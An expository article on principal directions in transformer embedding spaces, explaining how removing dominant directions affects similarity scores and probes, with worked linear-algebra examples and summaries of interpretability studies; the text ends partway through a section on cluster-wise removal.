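# Dominant Directions in Transformer Embedding Spaces: What Removing Them Shows About Where Task Information Is Stored

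## Principal directions and how one is removed from an embedding

A transformer language model is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its answers from them. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Its layers then alter these vectors in sequence. The vector for a token or a sentence at a given layer is called an embedding, or representation. An embedding has 768 numbers in BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, two models that recur in this research, and several thousand in larger models.

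Each embedding can be treated as a point in a space with 768 axes. The embeddings of many texts form a cloud that stretches a long way in a few directions and very little in the rest. To try to learn which part of the vector holds the information needed for a task, researchers delete one or more directions from every vector and measure how performance changes. Deleting the direction in which the cloud stretches furthest has raised performance, barely changed it or ruined it, depending on the model and the design of the experiment. Interpreting these results takes a little linear algebra, mostly to define "direction" and "delete".

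### Embeddings in encoders and decoders

BERT and relatives such as RoBERTa are encoders, which process a whole sentence at once. *WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) writes the output of such a model as a series H(0), H(1), …, H(L), with one set of token vectors per layer. The vectors in H(0) don't depend on context, so "bank" has the same word vector there in every sentence. From layer 1 onwards, each word's vector can depend on the words on either side of it. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base each have twelve layers (L = 12).

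Many tasks need a single vector for a sentence. BERT puts a special token, [CLS], at the front of every input, and its vector can stand for the whole sentence. Mean pooling instead averages the vectors of all the tokens, which works much better without further training. Across seven sentence-similarity datasets, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with human rankings, Huang and colleagues got 56.0 from the averaged last-layer vectors of BERT-base and 33.5 from the [CLS] vector. Averaging is also convenient for deletion experiments. Because it is linear, deleting a fixed direction from every token vector before averaging gives the same result as deleting it from the average.

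GPT-type models are decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes them in terms of a residual stream, the vector that each token carries through the network. The stream starts as a look-up vector for the token. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and all the updates so far. An update stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. An "unembedding" matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Many researchers also call the vectors in the residual stream embeddings.

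In pre-training, a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. For a classification task, developers usually put a small classifier on top of the [CLS] or averaged vector and train it together with the rest of the network. For sentence similarity, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, ran the same network on both sentences of a pair and trained it on the similarity of the two averaged vectors, for three passes over the data. Both methods change the weights, so the same sentence gets a different embedding and the cloud of embeddings changes shape. The direction in which the cloud is longest may therefore change too.

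### Finding the principal directions

Take n embeddings x₁, …, xₙ from one layer, each with d numbers. The first step is centring: compute the mean vector μ and subtract it from every embedding, which moves the middle of the cloud to the origin. The second step is the covariance matrix,

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any vector u of length 1, the variance of the cloud along u is uᵀCu.

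An eigenvector of C is a vector u for which Cu = λu, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If u has length 1, the variance along it is λ. C has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. These are the principal directions, numbered PC1, PC2 and so on from largest to smallest eigenvalue. No direction has more variance than PC1. The variance along a direction is also called its elongation, and the most elongated directions are called dominant.

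*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) shows three two-dimensional clouds of points. All three have variance 1 on the vertical axis, and their variances on the horizontal axis are 1, 3 and 75. PC1 therefore accounts for 50%, 75% and about 99% of the total variance, as the cloud's shape changes from a disc to nearly a line.

A language model's embeddings can lie close to a single line, with nearly all their variance along PC1. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small GPT-type model. The share was 5% in the input embeddings, 21% after layer 1 and about 93% from layer 3 to layer 5 (counting from layer 0). It was still 64% after the last layer, then fell to 6% after the final normalization, a rescaling just before the unembedding. In untrained copies of the network with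 random weights, the share never went much above 5%, so training produces the stretching along PC1.

The share of variance that PC1 holds depends on the tokens sampled as well as the layer. In a middle layer of GPT-2, PC1 held 97% of the variance when Delisle and Tan included every token, but 4% when they left out the first token of each text, which carries massive activations (extremely large values in a few coordinates). A reference to "the dominant direction of GPT-2" therefore needs to specify both the layer and the tokens. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports variance spread over more directions. In the six models it covers, which have roughly 5,000 numbers per vector, the top 30 principal directions together hold 40–90% of the variance.

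Without centring, the eigenvectors are those of C + μμᵀ instead of the covariance matrix C, where μ is the mean embedding. If μ is long enough, the leading eigenvector points mostly along the mean instead of along the direction of greatest spread. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the length of the mean was between a sixth and a half of the average vector length in the word vectors that preceded transformers, which give each word one fixed vector.

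### Directions and coordinates

A coordinate is one of the 768 numbers in an embedding, while a principal direction is generally a weighted mixture of all of them. A separate line of experiments switches off single coordinates with unusually large values or variance, called outlier dimensions, and its terms are easy to confuse with those for principal directions. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), for instance, uses "principal outlier dimension" for the coordinate with the highest variance, which is not a principal component.

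Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some coordinates of the residual stream in real models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, though in theory no coordinate should be special. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with the same behaviour and entirely different coordinates. A strong feature should therefore spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. In their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 unusually large coordinates out of 1,280. They tentatively attribute these to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter.

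A coordinate's axis nearly coincides with PC1 if the coordinate's variance is much larger than that of every other coordinate and its covariances with them are small by comparison. The axis is exactly an eigenvector if the coordinate is uncorrelated with all the others. For two coordinates with variances a and b (a the larger) and covariance c, the angle θ between PC1 and the first axis satisfies tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b). Variances of 75 and 1 with a covariance of 2 give an angle of about 1.5 degrees, so switching off the first coordinate is almost the same operation as deleting PC1. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, PC1 lies at 45 degrees to both axes. Deleting it then removes 90% of the variance, while switching off either coordinate removes 50%.

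PC1 always has at least as much variance as the largest coordinate, and can have much more, because it is the direction of greatest variance among all directions, including the coordinate axes. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. PC1 accounts for 70% or more in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied. The comparison is loose because the models and sampled tokens differ, but it is reason enough not to treat a result about one coordinate as a result about PC1.

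A rotation can turn a direction into a single coordinate. *OffQ* (2026), a method for storing a model's internal values at low numerical precision, does this to the leading outlier direction by multiplying the vectors by a matrix of eigenvectors.

### Deleting a direction

To delete a direction u of length 1 from a vector x, subtract the part of x that lies along u:

x′ = x − (u·x)u

Projection removal subtracts the part of x that lies along the unit vector u, giving x′ = x − (u·x)u. The dot product u·x (multiply matching entries and add up) measures how far x extends along u. For example, take x = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the part of x along u is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting it leaves x′ = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of x′ with u is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so x′ is at right angles to u and removing u again would change nothing.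 Setting the first coordinate of x to zero would instead give a different vector, (0, 1).

The deletion can drastically change how similar two embeddings appear. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing embeddings, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vector y = (1, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with x. Deleting u turns y into (−0.8, 0.6), and its similarity with x′ is −1. Two dimensions exaggerate the effect because only a line remains after the deletion, whereas a 768-dimensional space keeps 767 dimensions. But in both cases, a large shared component makes two vectors look alike, and without it the score depends on how they differ in the other directions.

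For k directions the formula repeats the subtraction:

x′ = x − (u₁·x)u₁ − (u₂·x)u₂ − … − (uₖ·x)uₖ

Principal directions are at right angles to one another, so the order in which they are removed makes no difference. Removing one direction u multiplies the embedding x by I − uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.

Otherwise identical experiments can differ in the value they give the component along u. The formula sets it to zero, which is also its average on centred vectors. On raw vectors, zero may be far from any value the model produces, so Delisle and Tan set the component to its average when they intervene on the residual stream. In a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 and the mean vector are nearly parallel (absolute cosine similarity 0.949), so setting the component to zero there is very different from setting it to its average.

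A centred embedding is a sum a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …, where aᵢ is how far it extends along the i-th principal direction, uᵢ. Removing the top k directions sets the first k of these numbers to zero, and removing the bottom k sets the last k to zero. Keeping only the top k is the same as removing the bottom d − k of the d directions. For example, Rajaee and Pilehvar kept the top 68 of 768 directions when they removed the 700 least dominant.

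Whitening keeps every direction but divides each aᵢ by √λᵢ, the standard deviation along that direction, so that every direction ends up with variance 1. Huang and colleagues write it as (E − m)UD^(−1/2), where the rows of E are the embeddings, m is their mean, the columns of U are the eigenvectors and D holds the eigenvalues. For the two-dimensional cloud with variances 75 and 1, whitening divides the long direction by about 8.7 and leaves the short one unchanged. Unlike a projection removal, whitening can be undone by multiplying back, as long as no eigenvalue is zero. However, it inflates directions that had almost no variance, including any noise in them. Delisle and Tan limit this by adding one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue before dividing. Some versions of whitening also discard dimensions, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning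 Data Selection* (2026) does in its method for choosing training data.

### Isotropy and why cosine similarity is a poor test of it

A cloud is isotropic if it has equal variance in every direction, that is, if its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix. In an anisotropic cloud, the variance is concentrated in a few directions. Much of the early research removed dominant directions to make embeddings more isotropic, which required a numerical measure of isotropy.

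The measure that Mu and Viswanath introduced starts from a partition function. For a set W of embeddings w₁, …, wₙ and a direction u of length 1,

F(u) = exp(u·w₁) + exp(u·w₂) + … + exp(u·wₙ)

I(W) = smallest F(u) / largest F(u)

If the embeddings spread evenly around the origin, F(u) is about the same in every direction and I(W) is close to 1. If they extend far along one direction, the exponentials in F(u) become very large there and I(W) falls towards 0. The original definition uses the smallest and largest values of F(u) over all directions. No formula gives these values, so Mu and Viswanath estimated the ratio using only the eigenvectors of WᵀW, and later papers use that estimate as the definition.

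I(W) is only a rough measure because it depends on the overall size of the vectors as well as the shape of the cloud. Four points at (±2, 0) and (0, ±1) have an I(W) of 0.53. Doubling all the coordinates keeps the shape but lowers the score to 0.17. The score also depends on the position of the mean, which doesn't affect variance. When Rudman and colleagues rotated one cloud, the score varied between 0.45 and 0.67. A likely reason is that the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, while F(u) and F(−u) can differ a lot. Their alternative, IsoScore, uses only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. It ranges from 0, when one direction has all the variance, to 1, when all directions have equal variance, and was below 0.18 for every transformer they tested.

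The most common test of isotropy has been simpler still. It averages the cosine similarity of random pairs of embeddings, and a value near 1 shows that the vectors all point roughly the same way. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) notes in its review of the measures that the average goes to 0 for any cloud whose mean is at the origin, whatever its shape. A value near 0 therefore does not show isotropy, although many researchers have taken it to. For example, if points are scattered evenly along a line on both sides of the origin, half of the random pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have −1, so the average is 0 even though all the variance lies in one direction.

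GPT-2's embeddings are a real example of an elongated shape that average cosine similarity does not detect. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) sorted them into clusters and centred each cluster separately. Randomly chosen words then had a cosine similarity near zero, but a plot showed the points lying around a horizontal line. With 20 clusters, I(W) was 0.26 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa, but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ for GPT-2. The exact exponent means little because of how I(W) responds to size.

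### Measures of performance

Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the task of scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning. In the usual datasets, people have rated each pair from 0 to 5, and the model's score is the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings. Spearman correlation compares the model's ranking of the pairs with the human ranking. It is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, though papers often multiply it by 100. For models that predict text, cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, and one can think of it as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing from. GPT-2's cross-entropy of 3.93 nats on the Wikipedia text that Delisle and Tan used corresponds to a perplexity of about 51.

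The covariance matrix is computed without reference to any of these tasks. Its principal directions are ranked by how much the embeddings vary along them, and embeddings can vary for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as sentence length or punctuation. Data analysts ordinarily treat variance as a good guide to what matters, so they keep the strong directions and discard the weak ones as noise. Mu and Viswanath instead removed the strongest directions, which they themselves called counter-intuitive, and got better word vectors. This leaves open whether the direction with the most variance also holds the information a task needs.

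## What removing a direction can and cannot prove

Embeddings can vary a great deal along a direction that has almost no effect on the answer. The effect of removing a direction also depends on the readout, which turns the embedding into an answer. The readout can be a cosine comparison, a trained classifier, or the remaining layers of the network. If it gives PC1 very little weight, deleting PC1 changes the answer very little, however much of the variance PC1 accounts for. For a weighted sum, the simplest readout, the effect can be calculated exactly.

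### Variance times sensitivity

Let the embeddings be centred and the readout be y = w·x, where w is a fixed vector of weights. Removing the principal direction uᵢ replaces x with x − (uᵢ·x)uᵢ, so the new output is

y′ = w·x − (w·uᵢ)(uᵢ·x)

The output loses the term (w·uᵢ)(uᵢ·x). The factor uᵢ·x differs from text to text, and its variance is the eigenvalue λᵢ. The factor w·uᵢ is the same for every text and measures how sensitive the readout is to the direction. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of the constant, so the lost term has variance

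λᵢ(w·uᵢ)²

Principal directions are uncorrelated, so these variances add up to the variance of y, and each direction has a definite share. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) states the rule that a direction's importance is its variance times the sensitivity to it, and adds that principal component analysis (PCA, the procedure that finds principal directions) captures only the variance.

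If the embeddings have three principal directions with eigenvalues 100, 4 and 1, the first (PC1) accounts for 100/105 of their variance, or 95%. If a readout weights the directions 0.05, 1 and 1, PC1 contributes 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to the output variance, and the other two contribute 4 and 1. PC1's share of the output variance is therefore 0.25/5.25, or about 5%. If fine-tuning raises PC1's weight to 0.5, its contribution rises to 25 and its share to 25/30, or 83%.

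| Direction | Eigenvalue | Weight before | Share of output variance before | Weight after | Share of output variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 100 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 | 83% |
| PC2 | 4 | 1 | 76% | 1 | 13% |
| PC3 | 1 | 1 | 19% | 1 | 3% |

The embeddings in this example are identical before and after, so PC1 is the same direction and accounts for 95% of the variance in both cases. Yet deleting it removes 5% of the output variance in one case and about 83% in the other. Real fine-tuning usually changes the embeddings as well as the weights, and the scores alone don't show how much of the difference comes from each.

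In real models, a direction's variance can be a very poor guide to its usefulness. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the direction that Llama-2-7B uses for a person's year of birth. They took pairs of people, copied the value along a candidate direction from one person's vector to the other's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed with it. The best direction they found by regression roughly halved the error compared with no intervention. Its variance was 3.83, compared with 25,570 for PC1 at the same layer. Salfati instead kept only the eight strongest directions in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2. These hold about 95% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441.

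A large share of the output variance means that the answers depend on a direction, but they may be worse for it. Let f be the correct answer, also centred, and let cᵢ be its covariance with uᵢ·x. Removing uᵢ changes the mean squared error of y by

2(w·uᵢ)cᵢ − λᵢ(w·uᵢ)²

The weight that minimises the error is cᵢ/λᵢ, the covariance divided by the variance. With that weight, removing the direction changes the error by cᵢ²/λᵢ, which is never negative, so removal can't help. But if the readout's weight is more than twice the best one, or has the wrong sign, the change is negative and removal improves the answers. A classifier trained on the embeddings should have weights fairly close to the best ones, but cosine similarity has no trained weights.

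### Why cosine similarity is so exposed to PC1

The dot product in the numerator of cosine similarity exaggerates an already dominant direction. It equals a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the components of the two embeddings along the i-th principal direction, which has eigenvalue λᵢ. For two unrelated texts, the variance of aᵢbᵢ is λᵢ², because each text contributes a factor of λᵢ. With eigenvalues 100, 4 and 1, PC1 accounts for 95% of the variance of the embeddings but 99.8% of the variance of the dot product (10,000/10,017).

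For example, suppose the second component of an embedding represents the content of a sentence. The embeddings (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 1, 0) then have the same content. Their dot product is −99 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine similarity is −99/101, or about −0.98. Removing the first direction turns both into (0, 1, 0), which raises the similarity to 1. The embeddings (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) have opposite content but a similarity of about 0.98, which falls to −1 after the removal.

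Removing the first component corrects the scores in this example only because the content is in the second. If the content were in the first, removing that component would destroy it. The geometry is identical in both cases, so high variance along PC1 is not a reason to delete or keep it. When deletion raises STS scores, as it has for some pre-trained models, it shows that cosine similarity had given PC1 too much weight for that task. PC1 may still hold relevant information that a readout with better weights could use.

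### When the readout is the rest of the network

The layers above an embedding have no single weight vector w, so *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses the Jacobian instead. This matrix records how much each of the model's output scores changes in response to a small change in each number in the embedding. It can replace w because the network behaves almost linearly for small changes. The paper combines the Jacobian with the output probabilities into a matrix G, so that the sensitivity to a direction v of length 1 is √(vᵀGv).

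In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the vector's width, and these directions changed with the context. Salfati, by contrast, found that sensitivity in GPT-2 was about the same in all 768 directions after averaging over tokens. The models and methods differ, but both results could be true, because if each context has its own small set of sensitive directions, the average over many contexts would look even.

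This makes it hard to justify a fixed list of important directions for a whole network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly criticizes PCA because variance alone can't capture much of the information of interest, which depends on the context or on the region of the space. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) states formally that high variance implies neither high nor low sensitivity. In its experiments, vectors trained to steer a model's output had only 1–2% of their squared length in the top tenth of the principal directions, compared with about 10% for a random vector.

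The Jacobian is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a dominant direction is a large one. PC1 in the Llama-2-7B layer has a standard deviation of about 160, so removing it moves a typical vector far enough that the network's response may be quite different from what the Jacobian predicts.

### Necessary and sufficient directions

A direction is necessary for a task if removing it destroys performance. It is sufficient if it supports performance on its own. The same terms apply to sets of directions, such as the top 10 or the bottom 700. A set can be sufficient without being necessary, as in this made-up example with four topics and two directions:

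| Topic | Component along PC1 | Component along PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | −30 | 1 |
| Politics | −10 | −3 |
| Music | 10 | 3 |
| Cooking | 30 | −1 |

With equal numbers of texts on each topic, the variances are 500 and 5 and the covariance is zero, so these are the principal directions, and PC1 has 99% of the variance. Either component alone identifies the topic, so each direction is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who deleted PC1 and saw no loss might conclude that topics are stored in the weak direction, while one who deleted PC2 might conclude that they are stored in the strong one. Information spread over many directions of a 768-dimensional embedding can have the same effect, because removing either the top set or the bottom set can leave enough information in the other.

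The example works because uncorrelated components can still be dependent. Zero covariance rules out only a straight-line relationship between two components, and here the PC1 component determines the PC2 component exactly.

Principal directions can't be copies of each other, though single coordinates can. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a vector h = (y, y), which holds the same value twice. Removing the first coordinate leaves the second copy intact. PCA would merge the copies into one direction at 45 degrees to both axes, and removing that direction would remove y completely. Redundancy between principal directions has to take a less obvious form, as in the four topics.

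Information can also exist only in a combination of directions. If the points (10, 1) and (−10, −1) belong to one class and (10, −1) and (−10, 1) to another, neither component alone can tell the classes apart, so deleting either direction reduces accuracy to chance. Each direction is necessary but not sufficient. Adding up the losses from separate removals therefore can't show what percentage of the information each direction holds.

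### Frozen and refitted readouts

Suppose a classifier for the four topics uses only PC1, with boundaries at −20, 0 and 20. Removing PC1 gives every text the same component in that direction, so the classifier gives every text the same answer and is right 25% of the time. A new classifier trained on the altered embeddings would use PC2 and classify every text correctly. Testing the original classifier (a frozen readout) shows whether it relied on the removed direction. Training a new one (a refitted readout) tests whether the remaining directions hold enough information for the task.

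In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models maths problems in eleven languages and took the residual-stream vector of the last prompt token. They used each language's average vector to estimate ten directions that separate the languages. They then deleted these directions and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the language. They kept all translations of a problem together in either the training or the test data, so no probe was tested on a problem it had seen in another language during training.

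Before removal, the probes had an accuracy of 1.0. The table gives the accuracy of frozen probes after removing ten directions of different kinds, and the lowest accuracy of refitted probes in any test. Chance accuracy is about 0.09.

| Model | Frozen: language directions removed | Frozen: top principal directions removed | Frozen: random directions removed | Refitted: lowest in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
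| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.357 | 0.364 | 1.000 | 0.9993 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.243 | 0.186 | 1.000 | 0.9971 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 0.946 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.9985 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.337 | 0.291 | 1.000 | 0.9993 |

The refitted probes show that the other directions hold enough information to identify language almost perfectly, whereas the frozen probes alone would suggest that the ten directions hold most of that information in three of the models. Removing the top principal directions, which Punglia and colleagues computed without language labels after scaling all vectors to the same length, lowered the frozen probes' accuracy about as much, so the drop isn't specific to directions chosen for language. Frozen accuracy also doesn't always fall as more directions are removed. In R1-Distill-7B, it was 0.925 after removing ten directions estimated by a second method and 0.995 after removing a hundred.

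Jiang found the same gap in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. Deleting a probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, but a refitted probe still decoded the depth perfectly. On two other tasks, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which looked like evidence that the models didn't use the information.

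To test this, Jiang fitted a probe, deleted its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. This removed 78–98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%. The models had depended on the information, and the first deletion had left most of it in place.

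A failed refit doesn't prove that the information is gone either, because the new readout may be too simple. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training suppressed a feature until linear probes scored close to chance. A more flexible probe based on decision trees still scored about 0.72, down from 0.93 before the suppression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a little noise to the vectors lowered its score to about 0.5, so the remaining information was fragile.

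A refit can also appear to succeed by fitting noise, so refitted readouts need separate test data. In a sample of n texts, an irrelevant direction will by chance explain about 1/n of the variance of the target. Emneby and colleagues fitted 4,096 directions to 8,000 people, so noise alone could have explained about half the variance in birth years on the data used for fitting. When they held out a fifth of the people, an ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.05 on the rest and 0.38 on those held out.

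### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Even a refitted readout that succeeds on new data shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses various grammatical properties to predict words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions, until linear probes did no better than that guess, and word prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Predicting words apparently didn't require the phrase information in the layer they tested, the last one before the prediction.

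Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a task for which the correct method is known. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with at least 20 bracket types. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Linear probes on the final layer's vectors partly recovered the nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth) and, less well, the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure (0.35).

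Deleting the depth directions barely changed accuracy. Deleting two of the distance directions did not change it, and deleting eight lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. Deleting random sets of two and eight directions lowered it by 20 and 49 points. Sharma and colleagues also blocked attention, the operation that copies information between tokens. Accuracy fell by 97 points when they blocked it from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match, but by only 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

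They conclude that the model depends on this one connection much more than on the directions their probes found. That seems right, but the directions also seem to help the model find the correct bracket, which complicates the claim that the directions are unused. In a further test, removing eight directions of the same kind from only the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, reduced the share of attention on the correct bracket by 0.78.

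This may be because the probes used the output of the last layer, and by then the search is over. The small loss after deleting the depth directions is also weak evidence about depth itself, since only a refitted probe could show that the information was gone.

A higher score can be as misleading as an unchanged one. Punglia and colleagues also altered Qwen2.5-7B's vectors only while it read the prompt, weakening the language directions in the middle layers and strengthening them near the output. The setting with the best maths results raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but part of this apparent improvement in reasoning came with a change of language. The share of answers in the question's language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

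### Controls

Removing directions can damage a model whatever information they contain, so the basic control is to remove the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated Elazar and colleagues' test for grammatical relations between words. Removing the directions for these relations with the original method cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing an equal number of random directions cut it to 4.7%.

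The method used 779 projections on vectors with only 768 dimensions. That many random directions normally span the whole space, so the control erased the entire vector, and the targeted removal erased almost all of it. A more precise method removed 41 directions, and accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. This is much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

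A sound comparison should remove the same amount of variance as well as the same number of directions, because directions can differ greatly in variance. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space has on average 1/768 of the total variance, about 0.13%, while PC1 can have over 90%. For probe directions, Jiang used random directions with variances within 20% of the probe's as the comparison. Removing these random directions did almost no damage, which showed that the damage from removing a probe direction came from that particular direction and not from the amount of variance removed.

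For PC1 the match is often impossible, because in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan measured, PC1 has more variance than all the other directions together. One can instead remove only part of the PC1 component. If PC1 has an eigenvalue of 100 and PC2 has an eigenvalue of 4, subtracting a fifth of the PC1 component moves the vectors as far, in mean squared distance, as deleting PC2 entirely (0.2² × 100 = 4). Comparing the two effects then shows which direction the readout is more sensitive to.

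Replacing the component with its mean instead of zero removes its information without shifting the average position of the embeddings. Suppose the component along PC1 averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a classifier gives it a weight of 0.5. Setting the component to zero lowers the output by 50 on average, ten times the standard deviation that PC1 contributes to it. A frozen classifier with a fixed threshold may then give every text the same label. Setting the component to 100 removes the same variation without the shift. The choice matters less for a refitted classifier, which can learn a new threshold, but it matters a great deal inside a running network, whose later layers stay frozen.

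Researchers should estimate the directions on different data from the data they test on. The lowest-variance directions are especially unreliable. If researchers compute 768 principal directions from 500 texts, at least 269 of them have zero variance, because 500 centred embeddings span at most 499 dimensions. Removing these directions leaves those embeddings unchanged but may considerably change the embeddings of other texts.

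Directions should be estimated on different data from the data used to test them. Emneby and colleagues used half of their prompts to find the principal directions and the other half to measure variances and covariances. Punglia and colleagues estimated their language directions on competition problems and tested the probes on primary-school ones. The number of directions to delete should also be chosen on separate data. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 ways of altering the prompt's vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, and the best one raised the score for correct answers in the right language by 1.6 points. They chose and scored it on the same problems, so they say the gain still needs confirmation on new ones.

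## Removing the top directions from pre-trained embeddings

In the earliest and simplest deletion experiments, researchers removed the strongest directions from a pre-trained model's vectors and compared what was left by cosine similarity, with no further training for the task. Scores nearly always rose, and GPT-2's more than doubled on one benchmark. Most of these results date from 2017 to 2023. They come from word vectors or from transformers with at most a few hundred million parameters, small by today's standards. Tests on newer models have only partly confirmed them.

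### All-but-the-Top

Mu and Viswanath worked mainly with word2vec and GloVe, two collections of word vectors with 300 numbers per word. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary and subtract this mean from each vector.
2. Compute the principal directions of the centred vectors.
3. Subtract from each vector its components along the top D directions.

Their rule of thumb sets D, the number of directions removed, to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates. In the main experiments, they removed three of the 300 directions from word2vec and two of the 300 from GloVe. They computed these directions from the whole vocabulary, which has three million entries in word2vec. An earlier method by Arora and colleagues computed a single direction from the sentences of each test dataset. For a dataset of news headlines, that direction may reflect what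 the headlines have in common.

On sentence similarity, with sentences represented by the average of their word vectors, removing the top directions raised GloVe's correlation with human scores (×100) from 49.2 to 56.8, but word2vec's only from 60.9 to 61.5. Before removal, GloVe was much less isotropic than word2vec, with an I(W) of 0.065 against 0.7. This fits the idea that removal helps most where a few directions dominate, though two sets of vectors are weak evidence. On seven word similarity tests, 13 of the 14 scores across both sets of vectors rose. The exception was GloVe on RG65, a small set of word pairs, where the score fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

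Analogies improved least, by about half a point for word2vec and a quarter of a point for GloVe. The predicted answer to an analogy question is the word whose vector is closest to a combination such as Texas − Houston + Chicago. Mu and Viswanath suspect that the subtraction already cancels the mean and part of the dominant components, so deleting them has less effect.

They attribute the gains to word frequency. When they plotted words by their components along PC1 and PC2, common and rare words appeared in different regions. Cosine similarity then partly reflects how close two words are in frequency, so "begin" and the rarer "commence" would look less similar than their meanings warrant.

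Transformers have the same problem in their input layer, where each token still has one fixed vector. *Learning to Remove* (Liang, Cao et al., 2021) found a correlation of about −0.7 between a token's frequency and its component along PC1 in BERT. The paper attributes this to pre-training. Each time BERT predicts a hidden word, training moves the correct word's vector towards the model's internal state and every other word's vector away from it. Rare words are almost never the correct ones, so training pushes their vectors in much the same direction.

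Liang and colleagues also tested whether it is best to remove a direction completely. They gave each direction its own weight αᵢ:

v′ = v − α₁(u₁·v)u₁ − … − α_d(u_d·v)u_d

A weight of 1 deletes the direction and a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged. They trained the weights to match human ratings of word similarity. When d was small, the weights were close to 1, so completely removing the first few directions was about the best choice. With more directions, complete removal began to hurt performance (above about 20 directions on word similarity), while performance with weighted removal held steady or kept improving.

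On one year's STS data, BERT-base scored 0.646 unaltered, 0.657 with one direction deleted and 0.714 with 120 directions partly removed. Partial removal had an advantage because its weights were learned from human ratings, and both methods used the number of directions that worked best on each dataset. Still, the decline under complete removal suggests that only the first few directions are mostly harmful, and that later ones contain both harmful variation and useful information.

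### Removing directions cluster by cluster

Above the input layer, token vectors form clusters, such as one for punctuation marks and another for verbs. Rajaee and Pilehvar argued that each cluster has its own dominant directions, which a single PCA over all the vectors can miss.

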